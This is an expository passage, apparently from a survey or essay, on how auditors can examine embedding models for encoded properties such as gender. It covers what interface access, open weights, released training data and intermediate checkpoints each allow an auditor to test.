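An auditor with only interface access can also change a finished embedding and see how a search ranking changes, provided that they can run the search system. The steering audit changes vectors inside the model, so it requires open weights, which anyone can download. Open weights also let an auditor keep a fixed copy of the model and find the layer at which a detail disappears.

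To find out why an embedding contains a property, an auditor also needs the training data, which many developers of open-weight models don't release. *Nomic Embed* (2024) criticizes developers for often leaving out their data sources, filtering methods and training code, and *Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B* (2025) makes a similar criticism. *Earth Embeddings* (2026) points out that proprietary code or data makes full reproduction impossible.

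Some developers now release much more that an auditor can examine. *mDenseOn with the mLateOn* describes search models released with both filtered and unfiltered training data, so an auditor can check what the filters removed. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a multimodal language model whose developers list every training dataset and publish copies of the model from several stages of training. Running the same probe on each copy would show when a property became readable.

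OpenEmbed, which Xie released in December 2026, makes this kind of audit possible for multimodal embeddings. An auditor could search all 51 million of its training pairs instead of a sample, and a property that occurs once per million pairs would appear in about 51 of them. Retraining the model without those pairs would test whether they caused the property to appear in the embeddings, though the auditor would have to repeat the training several times to rule out random variation. But open training data doesn't show how a company uses the embeddings, so an auditor who wants to find out whether a hiring system uses gender still needs access to that system.
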